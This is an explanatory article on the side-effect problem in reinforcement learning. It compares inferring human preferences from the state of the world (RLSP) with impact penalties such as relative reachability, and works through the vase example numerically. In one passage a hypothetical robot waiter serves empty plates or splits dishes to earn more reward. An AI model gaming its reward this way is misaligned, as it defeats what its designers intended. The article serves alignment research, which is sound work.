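# Avoiding side effects: inferring human preferences from the state of the world versus penalising impact

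## The side-effect problem and two ways to fill in a missing preference

In reinforcement learning, a designer tells an AI agent what to do by writing a reward, a rule that assigns numbers to what happens. The agent acts to collect as much reward as it can. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. Many side effects are harmless and a few are welcome. Research on the side-effect problem deals with damage that people would have forbidden if they had thought of it, but that the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid.

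The usual example of a side effect is a robot breaking a vase. In the version in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), a woman called Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot's reward depends only on being at the door, so it walks over the vase and breaks it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plain-language account of the same work, stresses that the robot correctly predicts that the vase will break but has no way to tell that this is bad.

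Agents also break things because their models of the world inevitably leave something out, so an action has consequences they did not foresee (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar). They also do damage while they are still learning by trial and error. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, set learning accidents aside by asking whether the side effect would still occur if an oracle gave the agent the best possible behaviour for the reward as written. In the vase example it would, because a more capable robot with the same reward would still break the vase.

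### Why nobody mentions the vase

The designer could add a penalty for broken vases. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) agree that this is possible for a robot that has to carry a box across a room, but point out that the robot might do many other kinds of damage, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implies indifference to the others, so an agent that maximises it will accept major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. Writing out every constraint by hand is laborious, and Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) add in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that the resulting list is brittle and unlikely to carry over to new settings.

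Shah and colleagues argue that people most easily forget to state the preferences that the world already satisfies. People ask a robot for things they don't have yet. Alice's vase is already whole, so she doesn't think to ask the robot to keep it that way.

Shah and Krasheninnikov ask their readers to imagine what could go wrong with a robot waiter that earns 1 for every dish it serves and does better by serving quickly. In their own list, the robot tracks dirt and oil onto clean furniture, knocks over a cabinet of wine bottles, and keeps serving when the electricity fails. It also serves empty plates, or splits one dish into several to earn more. Serving empty plates is specification gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in how the designer described the task itself, and an agent that avoided disturbing its surroundings might still do it. The robot dirties the furniture and breaks the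 bottles because nobody wrote down preferences that all the diners share.

The side-effect problem may persist in agents built on language models, even though their training text covers vases and furniture at length. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software engineering, argues that such agents have broad knowledge, but engineers cannot assume they will reliably apply the tacit part of it when the written requirements leave it out. It also argues that the agents' systematic search makes them good at exploiting omissions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists capturing what people intend, without leaving out important constraints or causing undesired side effects, among the open challenges.

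### States, rewards and values

Most work on both remedies uses a formal model called the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent takes an action, and a reward. At every time step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The initial state, $s_0$, is the state of the world when someone switches the agent on.

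Many of these models also discount the future. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its face value. The value of a state under a reward $r$ is then the most discounted reward that any policy can expect to collect from there:

$$V_r(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_k\right]$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward received $k$ steps later. The value of an action, $Q_r(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the agent must first take $a$ and can then act as well as possible. Both depend on the reward in the subscript. For example, a state with a broken vase can have a high value if the agent is rewarded for reaching a door and a low value if it is rewarded for arranging flowers.

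Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door, the route over the vase takes four steps, the route around it takes six, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The short route is worth $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$ and the long one $0.9^6 \approx 0.531$. The robot therefore breaks the vase to gain 0.125, and it would do the same to gain 0.001.

A feature is a measured property of a state. In Alice's room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether the robot is standing on a carpet, and whether it is at each of the doors. Shah and colleagues assume that a reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s) = \theta^T f(s)$, where $f(s)$ lists the features and $\theta$ lists their weights. The specified reward, which the designer wrote down, has a positive weight on the purple door and zeros elsewhere. The true reward, which expresses everything the designer wants, also has a negative weight on broken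 vases. A forgotten preference is a weight that is zero in the specified reward but should be nonzero. Experimenters hide the true reward from the agent and use it to score the agent's behaviour. Leike and colleagues call it the performance function.

The no-op is the action of doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The no-op is used to define what would have happened without the agent.

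### The part of the reward that says what to leave alone

Lindner and colleagues divide the reward into a task part, $R^{\text{task}}$, and an environment part, $R^{\text{env}}$, which describes how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever its task. The weight on the purple door belongs to the task part and the weight on broken vases to the environment part. Designers get the task part right more often because they have thought about the task they built the agent for, while the environment part has to cover everything else that could happen.

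Shah and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, which researchers in logic-based AI encountered in the 1960s. Anyone who describes actions in formal logic must also state what each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, in which painting an object changes its colour and moving an object changes its position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden. They don't imply that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour. One fix is to add a rule for every action and every property it does not affect. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, that takes almost $M \times N$ rules, so 20 actions and 500 properties would need close to 10,000. Logicians wanted to replace this list with a default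 assumption that an action leaves a property alone unless there is evidence to the contrary. They call this the common sense law of inertia, and after considerable difficulty they found workable ways to formalise it.

The designer of a reward faces a similar list and would like a similar default. But the frame problem is about predicting what will change, which the robot in Alice's room can already do. The robot lacks a default about value that better prediction can't provide: treat a change as unwanted unless there is some reason to think that somebody wants it.

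### Two remedies

One remedy is to charge the agent for changing things. Under an impact penalty the agent receives, at each step,

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state with which the actual state is compared, $d$ is the deviation measure, a formula for how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. The designer says nothing about vases. Krakovna and colleagues explain the role of $\beta$ with a second example, an agent that has to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but without broken eggs there is no omelette, whereas the robot can reach the door by another route at a small cost in time. A well-chosen $\beta$ makes the penalty larger than the little that the robot gains by trampling the vase (0.125 in the example above) and smaller than the reward for the omelette. The best-known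 deviation measures are relative reachability, which looks at how much harder it has become to reach other states, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which looks at changes in the agent's ability to earn other rewards.

The other remedy is to infer the missing preference from the state of the room. Alice has been walking around in it for some time. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, it would be broken. The intact vase is therefore evidence that she puts a negative weight on broken vases. The carpet provides much less evidence about her preferences, because the room would look the same whether or not she likes to walk on it. Shah and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), which infers a reward from the initial state. They then add that reward to the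 specified one. The same reasoning can identify things to do as well as things to avoid. For example, a basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked.

The penalty is the older of the two ideas. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017, dated 2015 on its title page), Armstrong and Levinstein considered very powerful systems, for which even "filter spam" is a dangerous goal because shutting down the internet would achieve it. They subtracted a weighted measure of impact from the goal instead of adding ever more safety clauses, and their baseline was the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues brought the discussion to ordinary machine learning, using an office-cleaning robot as their main example and making negative side effects one of their five research problems. They proposed an impact penalty, but also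 suggested that an agent might learn about the interests of the people around it, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. Relative reachability followed in 2018, and RLSP and the published version of AUP in 2019.

### The premise behind both

Shah and colleagues argue that an agent with an incomplete reward should assume that change is bad because a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for a long time and have already shaped it to their liking. Most changes will then make it worse, and doing nothing will often be among the better options. Three years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had made the similar but more cautious argument that side effects are probably negative on average, because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences.

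An impact penalty uses this premise as a reason for caution. It can be designed without knowing which features of the room Alice cares about, because a large change is likely to disturb some of them. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe it as a coarse approximation of $R^{\text{env}}$. RLSP uses the same premise to infer Alice's preferences, which could separate the changes she would mind from those she would welcome. However, it relies on the assumption that a person brought about the current state, and it requires a model of how that person acts and how the world responds. Shah and colleagues point out a case where the assumption fails. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it is not there because of anything they did, so RLSP would not infer that they want it, whereas a penalty on change does not depend on where the oxygen came from.

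The premise cannot be true of everything in the room. As Shah and Krasheninnikov note, anyone who gives a robot a chore wants some part of the house to be different. If Alice's room is a mess, its state is poor evidence of how tidy she wants it. The premise is most plausible for the things her request does not concern, which are also the things she is likely to forget to mention.

It also matters how one counts changes. Armstrong and Levinstein observe that everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, with effects that compound over time, so "a small change" has no obvious definition. The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related objection to the common sense law of inertia. In his example, a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on, so flipping the fridge's switch changes an astronomical number of things. The claim that most changes are for the worse, if it holds at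 all, holds only under a sensible description of the world. Both remedies need someone to supply that description, either as a list of features for RLSP or as a set of states, variables or rewards over which a penalty measures change.

One argument for penalties relies less on the state already being good. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, treat reward design as a repeated game in which designers write a reward, see what the agent does, and correct the reward. The correction comes too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment. On their view, the agent should preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward, whatever that turns out to be, which would make sense even in a room nobody had arranged. Their argument still partly depends on the premise, since they acknowledge that every choice of baseline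 assumes something about how the environment came to favour the correct reward.

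## How preferences are inferred from the state the agent finds

With unlimited computing power, a robot could learn a great deal from the room it finds. Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the ideal procedure: take every reward Alice might have, simulate how she would have behaved under each, and keep the rewards under which she would have left the room as it is. Nobody can run this, because there are far too many possible rewards and ways Alice might have behaved. RLSP is a version that a computer can run in a small world. It scores a reward by the probability that a person with that reward would have left the room in its present state, and adjusts the reward to raise the score.

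### What the algorithm starts from

RLSP observes a single state, the initial state $s_0$, which the robot sees in full. The designer has to supply everything else:

- the dynamics, meaning the transition function, written here as $P(s' \mid s, a)$
- a hand-written list of features $f(s)$
- a horizon $T$, the number of steps for which Alice acted before the robot arrived
- the earlier state $s_{-T}$ from which she started, or a probability distribution over the states she might have started from.

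RLSP also assumes that one person acted in the room, that her reward stayed the same, and that her plan ended when the robot arrived. The last assumption is odd because, if the robot arrived while Alice was baking, RLSP would treat the flour on the worktop as her goal.

Shah and colleagues call the known dynamics and hand-written features unrealistic. They wanted to show that the state of the world contains usable information about preferences, and they argue that an algorithm given only $s_0$ needs both the dynamics and the features.

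### How the model's Alice chooses

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually from a set of demonstrations such as recordings of a person driving. RLSP adapts a common method of this kind, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, to the case where the agent sees only the final state and not the behaviour that led to it.

The method needs a model of how people act on their rewards. It assumes that Alice chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability:

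$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q_t(s,a')}$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ measures how good it is for Alice to take action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$. If two actions are equally good, she is equally likely to choose either. An action that is better by 1 unit is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, and one that is better by 4 units is about 55 times as likely. Researchers call such a person Boltzmann-rational.

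The values come from a recursion that works backwards from the end of Alice's plan:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r_\theta(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a)$$

where $r_\theta(s)$ is the weighted sum of features, with weights $\theta$, and $V$ is zero once the plan has ended. This differs from the values defined in the previous section in two ways. Nothing discounts the future, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, a "soft" maximum, replaces the maximum over actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this Alice maximises her reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. The bonus lets the method treat her lapses as random mistakes. Without it, a single clumsy step could rule out every reward under which that step was not the best one.

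Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a more general argument for the formula. They assume only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available, where a wider margin means more erratic choices. They show that the least committal probability distribution satisfying that condition has this exponential form.

Real people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones, so the model is certainly wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note, however, that misjudging how erratic Alice is doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies when the method has her complete policy to learn from. The error can still scale the whole inferred reward up or down, which matters in RLSP because the robot later adds that reward to another one.

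### Five crossings

A much simplified version of Alice's room shows how strong the evidence from one state can be. In this version, Alice crossed the room five times before the robot arrived. Each time, she chose independently between two equally long routes, one of which goes through the vase.

If Alice is indifferent to the vase, she takes each route half the time. The vase survives only if she takes the clear route all five times, which has probability $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 0.03.

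If breaking the vase lowers her reward by 4 units, she takes the clear route with probability $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.982$ at each crossing, and the vase survives all five with probability $0.982^5 \approx 0.91$. An intact vase is therefore about 29 times as likely if she cares about it as if she does not. A robot that began with equal odds would end with odds of about 29 to 1 that she cares. If breaking the vase raised her reward by 4 units, it would survive with a probability of about two in a billion.

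This calculation charges Alice 4 units every time she walks through the vase's position, even if she has already broken it. One can also charge her differently. Gleave and Toyer prove that, in a world without chance, the model gives each complete path a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. That makes the alternatives easy to work out:

| When Alice pays the 4 units | Chance the vase survives if she cares | Odds that she cares |
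|---|---|---|
| At each crossing through the vase's position | 0.91 | 29 to 1 |
| Once, when the vase breaks | 0.64 | 20 to 1 |
| At the crossing that breaks it and at every later one | 0.98 | 31 to 1 |

The 0.64 is lower because only one sequence of routes spares the vase, while 31 break it. Each of the 31 is unlikely, but their probabilities add up. RLSP is closest to the last row, since it puts the weight on the number of broken vases in each state, and a broken vase counts in every state where it remains.

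The odds cannot rise above 32 to 1 however much Alice cares, because the vase cannot survive with a probability above 1. The limit depends on how likely an indifferent Alice was to break the vase. On the original calculation, one crossing would give odds of 2 to 1, while ten would give about 850 to 1. The robot's conclusion thus depends on the horizon $T$, and a later section covers what happens when the designer gets $T$ wrong.

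The inference also depends on the earlier state $s_{-T}$. Suppose there is an even chance that Alice started somewhere that never required her to pass the vase. The vase would then often survive whether or not she cared about it, and the odds that she cared fall from 29 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. An intact vase is good evidence that she cared only if she had plenty of chances to break it.

### Why effort leaves evidence and dust does not

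To keep the vase intact, Alice has to keep avoiding a route she would otherwise take half the time. Few rewards would lead her to do that, so when the robot finds the vase intact, it can rule out most other rewards. Dust, by contrast, settles on the vase under almost any reward Alice might have. Shah and Krasheninnikov conclude that a dusty vase gives the algorithm no reason to assign a value to dust.

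Suppose Alice has one chance to wipe the vase, and wiping takes 2 units of effort. If she is indifferent to dust, she leaves it there with probability 0.88. If she mildly likes dust, by 1 unit, she leaves it with probability 0.95. Finding dust therefore shifts the odds towards her liking dust by a factor of only 1.08.

A dusty vase suggests that Alice does not dislike dust enough to wipe it off, because if she disliked it by 4 units, she would have left it there with a probability of only 0.12. But this only weighs her dislike of dust against her own effort, and she might be very pleased if a robot did the wiping.

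### Adding up the possible pasts

In the five-crossings example, only one sequence of choices could have left the vase intact. In a real room, or even a small gridworld, Alice could have reached the same final state in many ways. RLSP does not try to guess which one happened. It adds up the probabilities of all of them:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{s_{-T},\, a_{-T},\, \ldots,\, s_{-1},\, a_{-1}} p(s_{-T}) \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

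Each term in the sum corresponds to one possible past. It is the product of the probabilities that Alice started in a certain state, that she chose each action, and that the world responded as it did. Only the probabilities of her actions depend on the weights $\theta$.

Jeon and colleagues suggest a shortcut that treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options. They include the state of a room among these choices, because if shoes are lined up at the entrance, somebody chose to have them that way. They model Alice as if she picked the final state directly from all the possible final states, scoring each by the average reward of the pasts that lead to it.

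The resulting formula is described as almost the same as RLSP's, but the difference can be large. In the five-crossings example, the vase ends up either intact or broken. Under the shortcut, an indifferent Alice would choose each final state with probability 1/2, so an intact vase would give odds of only about 2 to 1 that she cares. RLSP sums over possible pasts, which lets it account for the effort an outcome took. There are 31 ways to break the vase and only one to spare it, so RLSP gives much higher odds that she cares.

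### Improving the weights

RLSP searches for the weights that make $\ln p(s_0 \mid \theta)$ as large as possible. It starts with some weights, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the score rises fastest, takes a small step that way and repeats. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

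where $\tau$ runs over the pasts that end in $s_0$. In words: for each such past, work out which change in the weights would make it more likely, then average these changes, giving most influence to the pasts that are most probable under the current weights.

In a world without chance, the change for a single past has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) - \mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})$$

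The first term adds up the features along that past. The second, $\mathcal{F}_{-T}(s_{-T})$, is the total Alice would be expected to accumulate if she started again from the same place and followed the current weights. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes this as comparing what the person must have done with what she would do if she had this reward. A feature's weight rises if the feature appears more often in the pasts than in the prediction, and falls if it appears less often.

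In the example of the five crossings, suppose the feature is the number of times Alice walks through the vase's position. Every past that ends with an intact vase has a count of 0. With a weight of 0, the model predicts 2.5 such crossings, so the gradient is $0 - 2.5 = -2.5$ and the weight decreases. At a weight of $-4$, the model predicts about 0.09, so the gradient is about $-0.09$.

The intact vase always fits a stronger preference slightly better than a weaker one, so the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, and the weight would keep falling for ever. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, which makes extreme weights improbable. The evidence determines the sign of the weight, but its size depends partly on the standard deviation the designer chooses for the prior. In the example, the weight settles at about $-1.2$ with a standard deviation of 1 and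 about $-2.1$ with a standard deviation of 2.

When Alice acts, she doesn't know which of several results will follow, so the algorithm should not treat a lucky result as deliberate. To correct for this, the full gradient subtracts, at each step, the features expected to follow from the state that occurred and adds their average over the states that could have occurred.

### Computing the sum without listing the pasts

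With 5 actions and 20 steps, Alice could have chosen among about 95 trillion action sequences. Shah and colleagues avoid listing them by using dynamic programming, which solves a problem step by step and reuses intermediate results. For each new set of weights, the computation goes as follows.

1. Work backwards from time 0 to time $-T$ and compute $Q_t$ and $V_t$ for every state. This gives Alice's probability of choosing each action.
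2. Work backwards again to find the expected features still to come, starting from $\mathcal{F}_0(s) = f(s)$:
$$\mathcal{F}_t(s) = f(s) + \sum_{a,s'} \pi_t(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s')$$
3. For each state and action, compute how many more features Alice can expect once she has chosen that action than she could before choosing:
$$g_t(s,a) = f(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mathcal{F}_{t+1}(s') - \mathcal{F}_t(s)$$
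4. Work forwards from time $-T$ and compute $p_t(s)$, the probability that Alice is in state $s$ at time $t$. On the same pass, keep a running total $G_t(s)$, which starts at zero:
$$G_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \pi_t(a \mid s)\left[p_t(s)\, g_t(s,a) + G_t(s)\right]$$
5. Divide: the gradient is $G_0(s_0) / p_0(s_0)$.

$G_t(s)$ is a running total over every past that leads to $s$, where each past contributes its probability multiplied by the sum of its $g$ values. Pasts that reach the same state share the rest of the calculation, so the algorithm only has to handle each state once per time step. In a deterministic world with 1,000 states, 20 steps and 5 actions, each pass involves 100,000 combinations of time, state and action.

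The method still has to list every state. A room with 20 objects, each in any of 10 places, has $10^{20}$ states, so RLSP in this form works only in gridworlds and similarly small settings. Deep RLSP, the 2021 successor by Lindner, Shah and colleagues, replaces the passes over every state with learned models that simulate backwards from $s_0$.

### What known dynamics contribute

The five-crossings calculation relies on broken vases staying broken. If the vase is intact today, it must have been intact at every earlier crossing, so all five crossings count as evidence. The position of a light switch would be much weaker evidence, since Alice might have flipped it a hundred times and left it off by chance.

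The robot also has to know how easily the vase breaks. Suppose it wrongly believes that the vase survives half of all collisions. On the same simplified calculation, an indifferent Alice would leave the vase intact with probability 0.24 and a caring Alice with probability 0.74. The odds that she cares drop from 29:1 to about 3:1, although the room and Alice's behaviour are the same.

The robot also uses its knowledge of the dynamics to distinguish what Alice did from what happened naturally. If it did not know that dust settles by itself, it would have to attribute the dusty vase to something Alice did and would conclude that she wanted the dust there.

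People seem to rely on similar knowledge. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) review studies in which people infer from an orderly arrangement that somebody made it. This tendency can disappear or even reverse when gravity or another natural force could have produced the order.

There is also some evidence that people reconstruct possible pasts. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 participants 23 small grid-shaped rooms, each with a pile of cookie crumbs someone had dropped. The participants judged which corner the person had been heading for and, if there were several doors, which one they had used. A computer model answered the same questions by considering the paths an efficient walker might have taken, in much the same way as RLSP. Its answers correlated with the participants' average answers at 0.94.

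This supports the idea that the inference is a natural one. However, the study compared the model with the participants' judgements, not with what any real person had wanted, so it does not show that the inference recovers people's real preferences. The experimenters had also told the participants that the walker went straight to one of three goals, an assumption that would rarely be justified in a real room.

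Even small errors in the assumed dynamics are a concern. Skalse and Abate studied the standard models of human behaviour, including the one RLSP uses, and measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 0.5 they are close to unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed dynamics differ at all from the true ones, no inference based on these models can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

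This is a worst-case result, so a small mistake does not always ruin the inference. In the five-crossings example, a slightly wrong breakage rate would change the odds only slightly. The theorem also allows any reward, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward remains among them. RLSP restricts them to weighted sums of listed features. However, the theorem assumes that the algorithm knows Alice's complete policy. RLSP has only one state to learn from, so it has less information for detecting that its dynamics are wrong.

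### What features contribute

If RLSP could choose any reward function, it would choose a useless one that rewards Alice only for being in exactly $s_0$, because that best explains why she ended up there. Lindner, Shah and colleagues point out that a single state contains too little information to rule this reward out, so they did not let the algorithm construct its own features while learning the reward.

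Such a reward would not help the robot in Alice's room. Walking to the purple door takes the robot out of $s_0$, because its position changes. Every state other than $s_0$ has a value of zero, so reaching the door with the vase broken is worth as much as reaching it with the vase intact.

Features solve this because many states share them. A negative weight on broken vases applies wherever the robot is standing and whichever door it has gone to, so what RLSP learns from one state can guide the robot in thousands of others.

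RLSP cannot learn a preference about anything missing from its list of features. A designer who forgot to mention vases in the reward might forget them in the features too. Listing features is still easier than specifying the reward, since the designer only has to name the things that might matter, and RLSP infers whether Alice likes them and how much. Adding an irrelevant feature should do little damage, because if it does not help to explain $s_0$, the prior keeps its weight near zero.

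### Keeping every plausible reward

RLSP returns one set of weights without showing how uncertain they are. In the five-crossings example, the vase survives with probability 0.91 if breaking it lowers Alice's reward by 4 units and with probability 0.9998 if it lowers her reward by 10. Finding the vase intact is therefore strong evidence that she cares about it, but hardly helps the robot tell how much. The robot needs to know this if it has to weigh the vase against something else.

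Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that estimates the whole posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible set of weights given $s_0$, using a standard sampling technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm draws a set of weights at random from the prior, works out how Alice would behave under them, and multiplies the resulting probability of $s_0$ by the prior probability of the weights. It then proposes a slightly different set and calculates the same product. The algorithm moves to the new weights if their product is higher; if it is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise stays where it is. After many repetitions, the distribution of the weights it has visited approximates the posterior.

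In early experiments this version was slower and noisier than the gradient method, so it was not tested further. Each proposal requires solving Alice's whole planning problem again. Gleave and Toyer report the same difficulty for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in general, which as of 2022 researchers had demonstrated only in relatively simple environments.

Shah and colleagues also averaged the samples into a single set of weights, which lost much of the benefit of having a full distribution. They suggest better uses for it. A robot could avoid actions that would be bad under any of the plausible rewards, or identify which features it is unsure about. It could also ask Alice when she clearly cares about something that the specified reward would lead the robot to disturb.

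### Adding the inferred reward to the task

The inferred reward is not much use by itself. RLSP assumes that Alice was working towards $s_0$, so the reward it infers will probably rate $s_0$ at least as highly as any other state. A robot that starts there and follows only this reward will tend to choose the no-op. To get it to do its task, Shah and colleagues add the specified reward:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\, \theta_{\text{spec}}$$

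Here $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ contains the inferred weights, $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ contains the specified weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the task counts. The robot plans as usual with the combined weights.

In the previous section, walking over the vase gained the robot 0.125. If the inferred weight of about $-1.2$ counts once, when the vase breaks, the robot will take the longer route as long as $\lambda$ is below about 9. With the wider prior, which gave a weight of $-2.1$, the limit rises to about 17. Shah and colleagues note that widening the prior has much the same effect as lowering $\lambda$. They tuned $\lambda$ for their experiments, but a designer with a real robot has no true reward to check the setting against.

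Shah and Krasheninnikov describe the sum of the two rewards as a simple heuristic. The rewards will often conflict, because the inferred one is higher when the room stays as it is and the task usually requires some change. The inferred reward can also include what Alice happened to be doing. If she had been walking to the black door, the robot may learn a preference for the black door as well as for intact vases. Ideally, they say, the robot would detect such conflicts and ask Alice what to do. A later section covers other ways of combining the two rewards.

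Raising the weight $\lambda$ has the opposite effect to raising the penalty weight $\beta$. It makes the task count for more, so the robot becomes more likely to disturb things.

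## How impact penalties measure a change

An impact penalty subtracts β times $d$ from the specified reward, where $d$ is the deviation of the actual state $s_t$ from the baseline $s'_t$. Unlike RLSP, it doesn't require a model of Alice or of what she did before the robot arrived.

The baseline is a point of comparison, not a target. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses it to measure impact, not to judge an agent's performance. Most of the examples below are set in a static room, where only the robot changes anything, so the baseline can be the initial state. The next section covers rooms that also change without the robot's action.

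Engineers often write safety criteria as constraints rather than penalties. A designer could forbid the robot from making the initial state unreachable, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a robot could never make the omelette from the first section, no matter how high the reward.

### Unreachability

One way to measure a change is by how hard it would be to undo. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

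$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor used only for reachability. If $\gamma_r$ is 0.99 and $y$ is three steps away, the reachability is about 0.97. If the agent can never get there, it is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$ the number of steps stops mattering, and $R$ becomes the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach $y$.

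The unreachability measure is one minus the reachability of the baseline from the actual state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

Without discounting, this penalises only irreversible changes. With discounting, it also slightly penalises reversible ones. For example, a robot three steps from where it would otherwise be receives a penalty of 0.03.

A single irreversible act raises unreachability to its maximum of 1, so the penalty can't increase with further damage. A robot that breaks one vase gets the same penalty as a robot that breaks a hundred, because neither can return to the initial state. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of making an omelette. The task requires breaking eggs, so an agent rewarded only for being able to go back loses that reward even if it does nothing else irreversible, and it gets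 no extra penalty for setting the kitchen on fire.

### Relative reachability

Relative reachability takes every possible state into account, not just the baseline:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left(0,\, R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s)\right)}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. For each state $s$, the agent compares how easily it could reach $s$ from the baseline with how easily it can reach $s$ now. Any loss of reachability adds to the penalty, but the max sets the term to zero if $s$ has become easier to reach. The penalty is the average of these terms over all states.

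In Krakovna and colleagues' example of a room with two vases, breaking the first gives a penalty of 1/2. Their example has only two vases, but the definition applies to any number. Suppose a static room contains $n$ vases, each intact or broken, and the robot can break any of them but mend none. For simplicity, ignore the robot's own position and use $\gamma_r = 1$. The room then has $2^n$ states, and the robot can reach all of them from the initial state. Once it has broken $k$ vases, it can reach only $2^{n-k}$ states, a fraction $2^{-k}$ of the total, so the penalty is $1 - 2^{-k}$.

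| Vases broken | Fraction of states still reachable | Relative reachability penalty | Added by the latest vase | Unreachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |

The penalty for the first breakage is 0.5 whether the room has two vases or two hundred, because that vase is intact in half of all possible arrangements. An account published by the Future of Life Institute describes the penalty in a world without chance as the number of states lost. By that count, the penalty for the first breakage would be 2 in a room with two vases and 512 in a room with ten, so β would need resetting for every room unless the count were divided by the total number of states.

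Each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. Relative reachability therefore penalises breaking three vases more than breaking one, which unreachability can't do, but it penalises breaking eleven barely more than breaking ten. The penalty for breaking a vase also depends on how many are already broken. Suppose a robot arrives after someone else has broken three vases, and the average still includes the states in which those three are whole. The penalty for breaking a fourth would be only 0.0625. With β at 1, that is less than the 0.125 the robot gained by taking the shortcut in the first section.

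The penalty also doesn't depend on how much anyone values the vase. Breaking a cheap vase and breaking an heirloom both carry a penalty of 0.5. If a vase could stand in any of ten places, the penalty for breaking it would rise to 0.91, because the robot would lose access to ten of the vase's eleven possible conditions, and so to 0.91 of all states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in the average and learning those weights from human feedback.

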